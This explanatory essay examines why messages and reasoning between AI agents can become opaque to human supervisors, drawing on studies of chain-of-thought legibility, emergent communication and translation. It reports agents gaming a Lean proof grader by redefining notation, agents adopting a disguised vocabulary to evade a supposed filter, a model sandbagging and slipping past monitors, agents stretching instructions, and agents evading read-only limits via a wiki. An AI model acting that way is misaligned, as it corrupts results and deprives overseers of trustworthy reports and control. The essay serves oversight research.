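Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping a written message saves 1.3 seconds and the cache is 4 gigabits. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, the transfer alone takes 4 seconds, so text is faster. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection between two chips in the same data centre, the transfer takes 0.04 seconds, so sending the cache is probably faster.

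A bakery and its supplier, which use different models on different networks, therefore have little reason to give up English. Latent communication is most likely inside a single company's system, where an orchestrator and its helpers are copies of one model on the same hardware. Developers there could switch to it without asking anyone outside the company to adapt, and the messages between helpers are the ones customers are least likely to see.

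## Reasoning that departs from human patterns

Agents that write to each other in ordinary sentences can still be hard to follow if they reach decisions in unfamiliar ways. Reasoning drift is a gradual shift in agents' reasoning away from how people reason. It can affect the wording of the reasoning, the order and size of its steps, or the concepts it relies on, and each of these can change without the others.

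Suppose the bakery's buying agent normally writes to itself: "Stock lasts until Monday. Ask for Friday to leave some slack." If only the wording drifts, it might write "stk-Mon ⟹ FRI ✓", and the baker would have to decode the same argument. If the steps get bigger, it might write just "Friday", and the baker would have to work out the reasons. If its concepts change, it might rate each day on a mixture of humidity, traffic and unsold rolls, and pick Friday for its high rating. Even if it described this rating in perfect English, the baker wouldn't see why it was a sensible basis for ordering flour.

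### Chains of thought that people can't read

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model's chain of thought is somewhat denser than those of its predecessors and contains more jargon. On rare occasions, whole passages are almost completely illegible.

Anthropic found the worst passages when it reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. Older Claude models summarised each transcript and rated how surprising or concerning it was, and researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In a few training tasks with long runs, the model began using invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emoji.

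A card puzzle produced the most extreme examples. The model started each puzzle in understandable language, but in most of the long attempts its writing gradually became incomprehensible. In the extract that Anthropic published, the model joins nearly all the words with hyphens, puts arrows between cards, breaks up the text with rows of skulls, and at one point labels the jack of diamonds "THE-NEW-CANCER".

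A card player could probably work out some of this extract. The puzzle resembles the patience game FreeCell, in which a player can set cards aside in a few spare cells. The curly brackets seem to list the cards set aside, "FULL" follows lists of three, and the skulls seem to mark plans that need more space than is available. A card player might see what the model was stuck on, but would struggle to check its argument.

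Anthropic doesn't give a cause. One plausible cause is that the model was writing only for itself, so it could abbreviate without waiting for a partner to accept the new wording. If training rewarded only solving the puzzle, the model had no incentive to return to ordinary language in its notes.

Shortly before it uses a tool or replies to a person, the model usually returns to normal wording, though not always completely. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after long work the model's replies can contain dense chains of arrows and refer to thinking that the user never saw. The guide suggests an instruction that allows shorthand between tool calls but not in the final summary, which should use full sentences: "The vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs". Developers outside Anthropic receive only a summary of the model's thinking, so they can't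 easily judge how dense the original was.

Anthropic observed only one incident in which Mythos 5 agents deliberately changed their wording to conceal their reasoning. The agents were solving mathematics problems in a workspace they shared by accident, and they began killing each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was searching their reasoning for keywords and causing the trouble, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic's review of the training transcripts found little sign of deception, and Mythos 5 was generally worse than Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

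Other companies' disclosures are mixed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes how an OpenAI report on misaligned agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the helpers' chains of thought, presumably because readers would have struggled to follow the originals. Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier models but described its chain of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

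### How readable reasoning usually is

On exam questions, chains of thought have been almost entirely readable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the text, from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow throughout. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the text.

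The researchers tested the scoring by damaging good chains of thought. When they encoded the text or filled it with nonsense, legibility fell to between 0 and 50 per cent of the maximum. When they deleted paragraphs, coverage fell but legibility often stayed high. The two scores therefore measure different problems, roughly wording for legibility and the size of steps for coverage.

Five models averaged between 97 and 99.9 per cent for legibility and between 95 and 99 per cent for coverage. No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility. The scoring model took marks off for repetitive or convoluted passages, and DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese.

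These results are consistent with Anthropic's. Emmons and colleagues tested models from 2025 on hard questions and scored legibility only when the answer was correct, because a model may write a confusing chain of thought simply because it is confused. Mythos 5 became illegible during long runs, when it had time to build up its own shorthand. A high legibility score on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor will be able to follow agents that work overnight.

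Comparable measurements on long runs would help show how common the problem is. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish average legibility scores on the same scale for different types of task, and Google DeepMind already reports legibility in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish evidence, but the companies define and measure legibility differently, so nobody can rank them by these figures.

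A legible chain of thought can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman describe a test for one form of this. A researcher rewords the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, then checks whether the model does worse. If it does, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that an ordinary reader would have missed. The same test might show whether the skulls in the card puzzle helped the model.

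### Steps that are too large or missing

People skip steps when they write for colleagues who can fill them in. A strong model may likewise leave out a step that a weaker reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* by giving small models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and asking them to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings and averaged the small models' accuracy over all the lengths.

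For example, suppose a small model sees the first quarter of a text, then half, three quarters and all of it. If its accuracy at these points is 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, the average is 60. If its accuracy stays at 30 per cent until it has seen the whole text and then jumps to 90, the average is 45. The model ends up equally accurate in both cases, but the second average is lower because the decisive step comes in the last quarter of the text.

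The study covered 84,396 chains of thought by 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate, with 81 per cent of its answers correct, but its reasoning ranked 11th in usefulness to the small models. Across all the models, accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39, which barely changed when the researchers allowed for length. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which came third in accuracy and first in usefulness.

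Emmons and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B as one of their five models, and it scored 99.7 per cent for legibility and 96.7 per cent for coverage. DeepSeek-R1 had similar scores, but its reasoning ranked third in usefulness to the small models. Readable wording and complete reasoning evidently don't guarantee that a weaker reader can continue the reasoning. However, the small models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and a mathematician might easily supply a step that they couldn't.

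The order of the steps seems to matter less than whether they are present. Roytburg and colleagues counted how often each model backtracked by reversing a step or switching strategy. QwQ-32B backtracked the most and still ranked fourth in usefulness. Gemma-3-12B backtracked the least and wrote the shortest chains of thought, but it ranked seventh. Reasoning that backtracks takes longer to read, but the small models could often still use it.

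A model can also leave a reasoning step out of its text. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When researchers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning.

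How worrying this is depends on how much the model can do without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests that, without written reasoning, Astra can complete about half of tasks that would take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. That task length is uncertain, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour, because the benchmark has too few long tasks for a model this capable. If the estimate is roughly right, an agent built on such a model could work out a bakery's flour order without writing any reasoning for a supervisor to read.

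OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this wasn't intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes experts' fear that the model's design will hasten the loss of readable reasoning. Media reports suggest that the model is a "looped transformer", which can pass its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed these reports. OpenAI found in earlier tests that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, so fewer written steps would make supervision harder.

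### Concepts that people don't have

The best evidence that a machine can use concepts unfamiliar to people comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in its network that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to people.

The researchers represented a concept as a vector in one layer of the network. To keep each concept as simple as possible, they searched for the vector v that solved this problem:

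minimise ‖v‖₁ such that the concept's constraints hold

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Minimising this sum pushes most of the numbers to zero, which removes information the concept doesn't need. The researchers looked mainly for concepts behind plans of several moves, so they also drew on the search AlphaZero uses to look ahead.

They then kept only the concepts that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it contained information found in the network's representations of AlphaZero's games but not in those of human games. It counted as teachable if it helped another AI agent that didn't know the concept to do a task. The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title.

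All four grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions. In one position, most players would have taken a pawn with a rook and continued their attack on the kingside. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1 as part of a plan to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The players' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans.

This was a small study that compared four players' scores before and after. It also leaves open exactly what was new. Schut and colleagues count both new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as new, and they found that AlphaZero often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break with human principles. They suspect that people learn early which ideas belong to which positions, while AlphaZero never acquired those habits.

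Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machine concepts. Without the word "house", a speaker would have to describe one every time and couldn't form "houseboat". A useful new word has to be general enough to come up often but specific enough to be informative. A new word also reminds researchers that a machine's concept may only resemble the human one.

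The researchers tried this with a language model by adding new words to its vocabulary and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word let users control the length of responses, and another made responses more varied. Both taught the model a human concept. A third word stood for the model's own concept of a good response and helped the researchers see what the model favoured. Only this third trial addresses an observer's difficulty in understanding an agent.

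Hewitt and colleagues argue that a system with abilities beyond people's will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts. Others expect the gap to shrink as models improve, because larger models have become steadily better at human tasks. Evidence from chess supports Hewitt and colleagues, but AlphaZero is an imperfect guide to agents built on language models, which learn from human writing and begin with many human concepts. Reinforcement learning would have to move them away from those concepts. The illegible card puzzle is evidence that training can greatly change the agents' wording, but their concepts may not have changed with it.

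### When one agent's reasoning becomes another's input

Reasoning drift becomes interactional when one agent reasons from another's notes or conclusions. A strange chain of thought that stays with one agent is not interactionally opaque, because no partner has to understand it.

Notes that omit reasons can make agents' reasoning hard for people to follow. Anthropic's guide advises developers to give Fable 5 a place to record lessons from its work and to have it note why each one mattered. Suppose a bakery's buying agent saves "Order 46 sacks before a holiday" without a reason. The scheduling agent reads the note and books a larger lorry, and a third agent later takes the lorry as evidence that holiday demand is rising. The baker can read all three records but can't work out the reason for the first.

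Anthropic found a real case of a conclusion passing between agents in this way. A human had told a supervising agent and its subagent not to edit a running job, and both had acknowledged the instruction in writing. The supervising agent later gave the subagent an instruction, which the subagent cited as approval to edit the job. Anyone reading the log could follow the wording and see that the inference was wrong, so the exchange wasn't opaque, but the supervising agent's message made a bad inference look like permission. Anthropic saw agents stretch human instructions like this in less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored.

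A harder case would be a plainly worded message from which only the agents draw the right conclusion. For example, the buying agent might write, "The council repaired the street lamps yesterday," and the scheduling agent might then send six fewer sacks, because both learned in training that lamp repairs come before an evening market where a rival sells cheap bread. The message would be true and its words would have their ordinary meanings, so looking them up wouldn't help the baker understand the scheduling agent's response.

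In this example, the comprehension gap depends on what the tester asks. The baker and the scheduling agent both answer correctly when asked what the council did. When asked how many sacks will arrive, the agent might be right 95 per cent of the time and the baker 25 per cent, a gap of 70 points. A test that covers only the literal content of messages would miss this gap.

Whether the exchange is interactionally opaque also depends on what the buying agent was doing. If the tester had told it to request a smaller delivery and it chose the sentence about lamps, it relied on the scheduling agent to infer the request, and the exchange is opaque. If it was just passing on local news, only the scheduling agent's reasoning was strange. The tester could distinguish the two cases by varying the order the buying agent has to convey and checking whether its news about the lamps changes too. In either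 case, a supervisor could read the messages but not understand from them why the delivery shrank.

AlphaZero's queen move is similar in some ways. Any player can read "Qc1" and put the queen on the right square, but most would need to study the position to see the point of the move.

### Whether people could learn it

One reply is that unfamiliar reasoning becomes familiar once somebody teaches it. The grandmasters' progress supports this, and so does some of the jargon in Emergence World, such as "clean null", which a sentence of explanation makes clear.

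The chess study is weaker support than it may seem, because the researchers discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another AI agent. The study shows that people could learn the remaining concepts, but not how many useful ones were discarded. The pupils were also among the best players in the world. Hewitt and colleagues stress that a new concept must be within the learner's reach, using psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. An idea that a world champion can grasp from a few examples may be far beyond a club player.

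People can also take a long time to learn the concept behind an AI's decision. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Nine years later, Hewitt and colleagues wrote that nobody yet understood the general concept behind it. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so players can test an explanation against other positions. A baker who wants to test the theory about street lamps has to wait for the council to repair more of them, and other things will have changed by then.

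Teaching is therefore most realistic for specialists who oversee the same system for years and can check their understanding against results. It is less so for a company that replaces its agents' model every few months, since an expert would have to check each time whether the old lessons still applied. Developers could instead reward models for reasoning in familiar steps, although some researchers want developers to leave the chain of thought unsupervised in training. Even if the landlord's expert eventually understands why two agents turned down a tenant, the tenant still needs an explanation she can follow before her deadline to appeal.

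## Why coherent behaviour does not explain itself to an observer

The agents that turned down the tenant may treat every applicant consistently and pass each other exactly the information they need. It is tempting to infer that anyone who reads their messages carefully could explain the decision. The following argument gives reasons to resist that inference:

1. To understand a joint decision, an observer has to recover what each message contributed to it.
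2. What a message contributed depends on conventions and context that the partners share.
3. As partners interact, they add conventions and context that the observer lacks.
4. Successful behaviour fits more than one reading of the messages, so success alone doesn't tell the observer which reading is right.

Coordination between agents can therefore hold steady or improve while an outsider's understanding of it falls. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens and how large the gap in understanding becomes.

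*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) gives an example of behaviour that fits several readings. Two self-driving cars that can't see each other have to cross the same junction without colliding, and they exchange messages made of numbers. The messages might give each car's exact position at every moment, or just announce when it enters and leaves the junction. Someone who watched the cars cross safely a thousand times couldn't tell which. If roadworks moved the edge of the junction, cars that exchange positions could still work out whether their paths cross, but cars that announce their entry would need to agree on where the junction now begins.

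### Whether prediction is enough

One objection is that people usually need to know only what the agents will do, not what each message contributed. Airline passengers, for example, don't follow the exchanges between pilots and air traffic controllers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can predict many complex systems by treating them as if they had beliefs and goals, without knowing how they work inside. A baker can predict next Thursday's delivery this way by assuming that the agents want to keep the bakery supplied with flour. This is probably enough for a cheap, routine order.

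Predictions based on past behaviour become less reliable when conditions change. Suppose the agents have arranged a delivery of 40 sacks every Thursday for a year, at prices between £15 and £19 a sack. They may have agreed to deliver 40 sacks at any price, or only while the price stays below £20. Both possibilities fit every delivery so far. If the price rises to £21, the baker would receive 40 sacks under the first agreement and none under the second. A baker who knew which agreement the agents had made could prepare.

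Predicting a decision accurately also may not explain it. A statistical model that correctly predicted 95 per cent of the landlord's refusals wouldn't show whether the agents had confused this tenant with someone else, which she needs to know to appeal.

The objection does show that the argument's standard is too strict in covering each message. An observer can ignore greetings and acknowledgements and look for the messages that affected the decision. A tester can search for these by replacing one message at a time and rerunning the exchange. However, if either of two messages would have been enough to produce the decision, replacing one doesn't change it, so the tester also has to try pairs. A log of 100 messages contains 4,950 pairs. A supervisor who knows what the messages mean can avoid much of this work.

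### Whether coherence settles the meaning

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that behaviour leaves meaning open. He imagined a linguist who studies an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the speaker might mean an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and a different translation of that word could make the answer fit a rival meaning of "gavagai". Quine concluded that two incompatible translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers were disposed to say.

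Donald Davidson accepted much of this but put more weight on how sentences constrain each other. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he argued that an interpreter has to assume that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about the world around them, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If "gavagai" also turns up in sentences about ears, hunting and stew, a translation has to make most of those sentences sensible too. Davidson later argued that if nobody could interpret an activity, nothing could show that it was speech.

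If agents' messages guide their behaviour coherently, an interpreter has plenty of evidence, and more coherence should mean more evidence. This is a serious objection to the argument about agents.

The objection is strong because an observer who can match messages with actions may need very little data, as the bakery signalling game shows. Suppose the bakery has ten entrances and the agents use ten signals, one for each. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible codes. The number falls each time the observer sees a new signal and where the driver then goes. After seven different signals, 3! = 6 codes remain, and after nine, only one.

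This calculation assumes that the observer already knows the possible meanings. The driver may go to the yard gate whenever the buying agent sends a 4, but the signal could mean "the yard gate" or "the entrance farthest from the market". Both readings lead the driver to the same place unless the market moves to the other side of the bakery. Some rival readings, such as "rabbit" and "rabbit parts", are harmless because no rabbit will ever appear without its parts. A supervisor has to worry about readings that agree on every past case but differ on a future one.

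Davidson's interpreter also has advantages that many supervisors lack. The interpreter stands beside the speakers, sees what they see and can keep asking questions for as long as necessary. An auditor may open a log months later without access to the files the agents were using.

Charity can also mislead observers by encouraging them to find sense in a text that has none. Kozobarich describes AI Village agents building a game together. Each day, some of them might secretly become saboteurs, who had to slip a reference to an egg into the code. A DeepSeek model noticed that GPT-5 had indented its code badly. It assigned the letters E and G to the irregular spaces, obtained the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG and treated this as a possible egg reference. The spacing contained no hidden message, but this interpretation was consistent and fitted what the group already suspected. The group voted GPT-5 out.

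Davidson gives good reason to doubt that agents' messages could remain uninterpretable to someone with unlimited evidence. But a supervisor has to act by a deadline on limited evidence, which can fit several readings of the messages.

### Whether the complete log is enough

One could also object to the claim that interaction adds conventions and context the observer lacks. An observer with the whole log can see how every convention developed, so they should be able to learn it as the partners did.

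In Schober and Clark's experiments, overhearers did worse than listeners who could reply, even when the overhearers heard every word from the beginning. The speaker stopped explaining once the listener had understood, whether or not the overhearer had.

A message log may also leave out what the messages are about. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark had directors describe the tangram figures to one partner for six rounds and then to a second partner, who had spent the first conversation in one of four positions. The table shows how long the new pair needed for its first round. The directors had got down to about 50 seconds a round with their first partners.

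| Where the second partner had been | First round together |
|---|---|
| Silent at the director's table, with a view of the figures | 70 seconds |
| In another room, watching and listening by video | 128 seconds |
| In the same room, hearing everything but not seeing the figures | 217 seconds |
| In another room, doing something else | 196 seconds |

Partners who had heard the whole conversation without seeing the figures were no faster than complete newcomers. A supervisor who has two agents' messages but not their files is in a similar position. The times also depend on how much the directors expected the second partners to know, so they don't measure how much those partners had understood. Directors gave fuller descriptions to the people who had watched by video than to those at the table, although both groups had seen and heard the same things.

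The best evidence against a large gap comes from *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025), which used chat transcripts from earlier tangram games. People who had not played each read the messages about one figure and tried to pick it out of 12. In the first comparison, 60 outsiders were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. Descriptions from the last round tended to be only slightly harder to match than those from the first. The figure being described affected difficulty more than how long the players had played together.

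Boyce and colleagues then chose ten games in which the players had developed especially idiosyncratic names, and recruited 196 people to read one game each. Half read the descriptions in their original order and half in a random order. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.24, and having been a player multiplied them by a further 4.35. If a reader with the shuffled transcript were right 60 per cent of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), the same reader would be right about 77 per cent of the time with the transcript in order, and about 94 per cent as a player. The effect of having been a player may be overestimated, since the original players may have tried harder.

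These results support the claim that taking part in a conversation gives people an understanding they can't get from its log, but they also show that outsiders can understand a great deal. People share associations, so a stranger can often guess why a figure is called an ice skater. Outsiders found descriptions much easier to understand when they resembled those of other groups. In some larger groups, and in some where listeners could reply only with emoji, later descriptions were at least as easy to understand as earlier ones, so interaction doesn't always move wording away from common usage.

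Supervisors of agents would probably do worse than these outsiders. The outsiders chose from 12 visible pictures and learned after each answer whether they were right, while an auditor has no list of options and may never learn whether an interpretation was correct. Agents may also rely on associations that people don't share, as Carmeli and colleagues' covert codes suggest. But a model can reread a log many times without getting tired, and newcomers learned GlossoGen's languages from use. The claim that interaction adds something the observer lacks is therefore sound, but the evidence from people suggests that the gap can be modest and that good records can reduce it.

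### Translating the messages

If a supervisor can't learn the agents' conventions, a program might translate them. Ordinary machine translation learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and nobody has such pairs for a language that two agents have just developed. Andreas and colleagues instead treat an agent's message and an English phrase as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

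The method needs records of agents playing a game with each other and of people playing the same game. For each message, it calculates how likely each possible situation is, given that the speaker chose that message. It then compares these probabilities with the ones for each phrase that people used, and picks the phrase with the smallest difference. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single context is:

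D = Σ p(situation | message) × log [ p(situation | message) ÷ p(situation | phrase) ]

The sum is over all possible situations. D is zero if the message and the phrase support exactly the same beliefs. The method averages D over the contexts in which the message is likely to occur.

Suppose that when the bakery's buying agent sends a 1, there is a 90 per cent chance that today's entrance is the yard and a 10 per cent chance it is the street. When people say "use the yard", the chances are 95 and 5 per cent, and when people say "either is fine", the chances are 50 and 50. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.02 for "use the yard" and 0.37 for "either is fine", so the method translates the 1 as "use the yard".

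Andreas and colleagues also considered choosing the phrase that makes the listener act correctly, and explained why that would be a mistake. In their example, one language has a separate word for each of three shapes, and another distinguishes only between shapes with few sides and shapes with many. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the shape's size. For a large hexagon, the accurate translation is "many", but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. A translator rewarded for good results would therefore have to "lie". A supervisor using such a translator could work smoothly with the agents and still have false beliefs about what the agents had told each other.

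Translating for belief lowers performance only slightly under ideal conditions. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the average difference between message and translation is at most D, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in average reward. For D = 0.02, that limit is 0.2, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

The method worked well on simple games in which a speaker described one of two colours or birds, but it struggled with the two cars. In that test, a listener read a message and had to decide which of two situations the car had been in. The listener was a simple program that imitated people's judgements and agreed with real people 77 per cent of the time. It was right 57 per cent of the time with translated messages, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and 77 per cent of the time with messages that people had written. An agent that read the original numbers was right 85 per cent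 of the time, so even after translation there was a gap of 28 percentage points between agent and outsider.

The method is also limited to phrases that people said while they played the game, so it can't express a distinction that agents make but people don't.

Later methods are meant to work without matched situations. In unsupervised translation, a program processes a large body of text in each language separately and looks for similar patterns in how expressions occur together. It makes a rough translation, translates that back, and adjusts itself until the result matches the original. Levy, Paradise and colleagues applied this method in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) to languages that small networks had developed in picture games, and found that languages from games with more varied content were easier to translate. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues had proved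 something similar in 2023 for two simplified models of language, in which errors fall as the language becomes more complex and as the two languages have more in common. A rich language may therefore be easier to translate than a few terse codes, which give the program little structure to work with.

Translating back is a weak check on accuracy. Suppose the program translates the bakery's 0 as "street" and its 1 as "yard", when the agents mean the opposite. When it translates back, it makes the same mistake in reverse and recovers every original message. The translations are also fluent and the agents behave sensibly, so an observer can't find the error from the text alone and has to compare the translations with events outside it, such as where the driver went.

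A stricter test checks whether the translation recovers instructions that the tester gave the sender. The tester can also use the translation to predict how the partner will respond in a new situation, especially one where rival readings predict different responses. Both tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. If the agents' conventions change after the test, the translator may keep producing confident-sounding English based on the old ones.

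A copy of the agents might translate their messages more accurately, because similar models tend to invent similar codes. But a copy may also share the agents' mistakes, and if the agents had a reason to hide something, the copy might have it too. A company that relies on such a translator still needs some answers it can check independently.

### Decisions without a complete record

An observer with a perfect translation of every message may still be unable to explain a joint decision, because each agent also acts on information it never sends. Suppose the agents for a bakery, a mill and a haulier have to agree on a delivery day. The bakery can receive flour on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. The mill can supply it on Wednesday, Thursday or Friday. The haulier has a free lorry on Tuesday, Thursday or Friday. One agent proposes Wednesday, the haulier's agent declines, another proposes Thursday,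 and all three accept.

Thursday is the only day that suits everyone, but none of the agents has this information. Each has only its own three days and the answers it received. An auditor who obtains the records of any two agents finds two possible days, and needs the third agent's records to see why one of them was ruled out. The messages are in plain English, but the reason for the decision is split across three separate contexts.

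How easily someone can assemble those contexts depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and could save all of their contexts. Under federated governance, several organisations follow shared rules but none controls the whole system, so an investigator may depend on other organisations for their records. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and an investigator may not know whom to ask. Reid and colleagues list communication that drifts "beyond human legibility" as one failure of such systems. They also note that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last.

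The contexts also change while the agents work. Kozobarich found that when agents in the AI Village summarised their memories, they often kept the facts and decisions but lost the uncertainty and reasoning behind them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, wrote: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." If the haulier's agent saves only "Thursday agreed", a later copy of it can't explain why Wednesday didn't work.

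A saved memory can also contain an error that a reader could correct by checking the original log. During the sabotage game, an agent called Claude Code had a technical fault and the others voted it out. An administrator confirmed the next day that the fault was real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Someone who read only that memory file would have misunderstood the reason for the vote.

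Saving every context before it changes would help, but it would produce a lot of text. A hundred agents, each with 200,000 tokens of context, hold 20 million tokens in total, or roughly 15 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them once would take a person about 1,000 hours. Sampling and automatic search can reduce how much people have to read.

In some cases, though, there may be no relevant passage to find. Darius and colleagues constructed a scenario in which agents trade energy in a hierarchical smart electricity grid, to identify risks that come from interaction rather than from any single agent. They examine herding that destabilises the market, tacit collusion, chaotic markets caused by mixing different kinds of agents, and communication that emerges among the agents. They call behaviour emergent if it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody can deduce or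 explain it from the behaviour of the parts alone.

In a power grid, for example, the agents running 1,000 household batteries might learn to hold back power when a neighbour's bid drops by a fraction of a penny. If each agent holds back 2 kilowatts, together they withhold 2 megawatts and push up the price. An engineer could read every agent's notes and find only a sensible local reason, such as "price likely to rise, wait". The drop in the bid works as a signal, but perhaps no agent described it as one. To discover what it does, the engineer would have to change bids and watch how the other agents respond.

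The grid and the batteries are imaginary, so they show only that such a pattern is conceivable. They do reveal that people who supervise agents by reading logs often assume that an agent states the reason for the group's behaviour somewhere in the record.

### A team that cheated in plain English

A Google DeepMind experiment shows how much can go wrong even when messages remain readable. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to study cheating. They gave 71 mathematical problems, from easy exercises to open questions, to 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, message each other directly and read a library of every accepted solution.

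According to the technology site tbreak, the automatic grader searched for forbidden keywords, compared the fixed parts of each file with a template and confirmed that the file compiled, but it didn't check whether the proof established the original statement. After 57 minutes the agents had solved 37 problems legitimately. One agent, prover-theta, then found that it could redefine the notation in a file so that the goal became trivially true. The fake proofs went into the library, where other agents copied the trick, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved.

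The agents learned from each other how to fool the grader, and their rate of solutions roughly doubled, from 0.65 to 1.26 a minute. Someone who watched only the score would have seen a successful team, because the increase was consistent with both honest progress and cheating. This is what the argument about coherent behaviour would lead us to expect.

The messages made it easy to tell these readings apart. Prover-theta had logged its discovery as an "elegant_answer_hack". About 24 per cent of the agents refused to use the trick and objected to it. One warned others that the proofs in the library were "FAKE", and another announced on the public board, "This conference is a sham!" Jack Clark, in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, adds that several agents sent the organisers technical descriptions of the flaw and suggested fixes. A person could have understood these complaints immediately,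 and one who knew some Lean could also have seen the changed notation in the fake proofs.

The reports therefore contain no evidence that unreadable messages helped the exploit spread. It spread because the grader accepted false proofs, the library distributed them, and nobody was monitoring the feedback channel in real time. The agents that objected also could not remove a fake proof or penalise whoever submitted it.

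The case shows how unevenly information can spread through a group. Nine per cent of the agents spread the exploit and another 5 per cent switched to it after hesitating, but 62 per cent never noticed it. An investigator who asked one agent at random what had happened would most likely have heard about ordinary mathematics. The researchers could reconstruct the sequence afterwards because all the agents were on one system with a shared board and library. When they repeated the experiment, they found the same division into groups.

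Readable messages can also go unsupervised because nobody knows where to look. Clark's newsletter describes agents, apparently from OpenAI, that were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They found a way to post about 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Outside researchers could read the posts once they found them. By contrast, the DeepMind agents used channels their organisers had provided, which tbreak says allowed honest agents to see the fraud and organise against it.

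The cheating in the DeepMind case would have been harder to stop if the agents had developed a private shorthand during the first hour. The objectors could still have warned each other, and the cheats could still have shared their trick. But an organiser who opened the feedback channel at 12:20 would have seen that the agents were suddenly writing a lot, and might not have been able to tell whether they were complaining or celebrating.

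## Norms for the wording of messages

An organiser who opens a log during an incident can follow it only if the agents were already writing readable messages. Before the agents start work, developers therefore have to decide how those messages should be worded. Engineers began writing rules for messages between software agents in the 1990s, and researchers have since suggested others.

| Norm | What agents have to do | Evidence so far |
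|---|---|---|
| Plain language | Write to each other in ordinary human language | Tests in games and short simulations |
| Fixed format | Put every message into a standard form | Long use in engineering, though not as a protection against opacity |
| Shared glossary | Record a definition for each term they coin | Proposal only |
| Grounded vocabulary | Tie each word to measurements | Tests on 37 datasets, with agents that start without a language |
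| Human participation | Develop their language with a person as one of the partners | One experiment with 15 mixed pairs |
| Restatement check | Act the same way on an outsider's paraphrase | Proposal only |

### Plain language

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed "interpretable machine language" among 29 areas of research that might help people survive advanced AI. They compared it to regulations that make companies keep legible records of their communications. Such records make corruption harder, though people still find ways around them.

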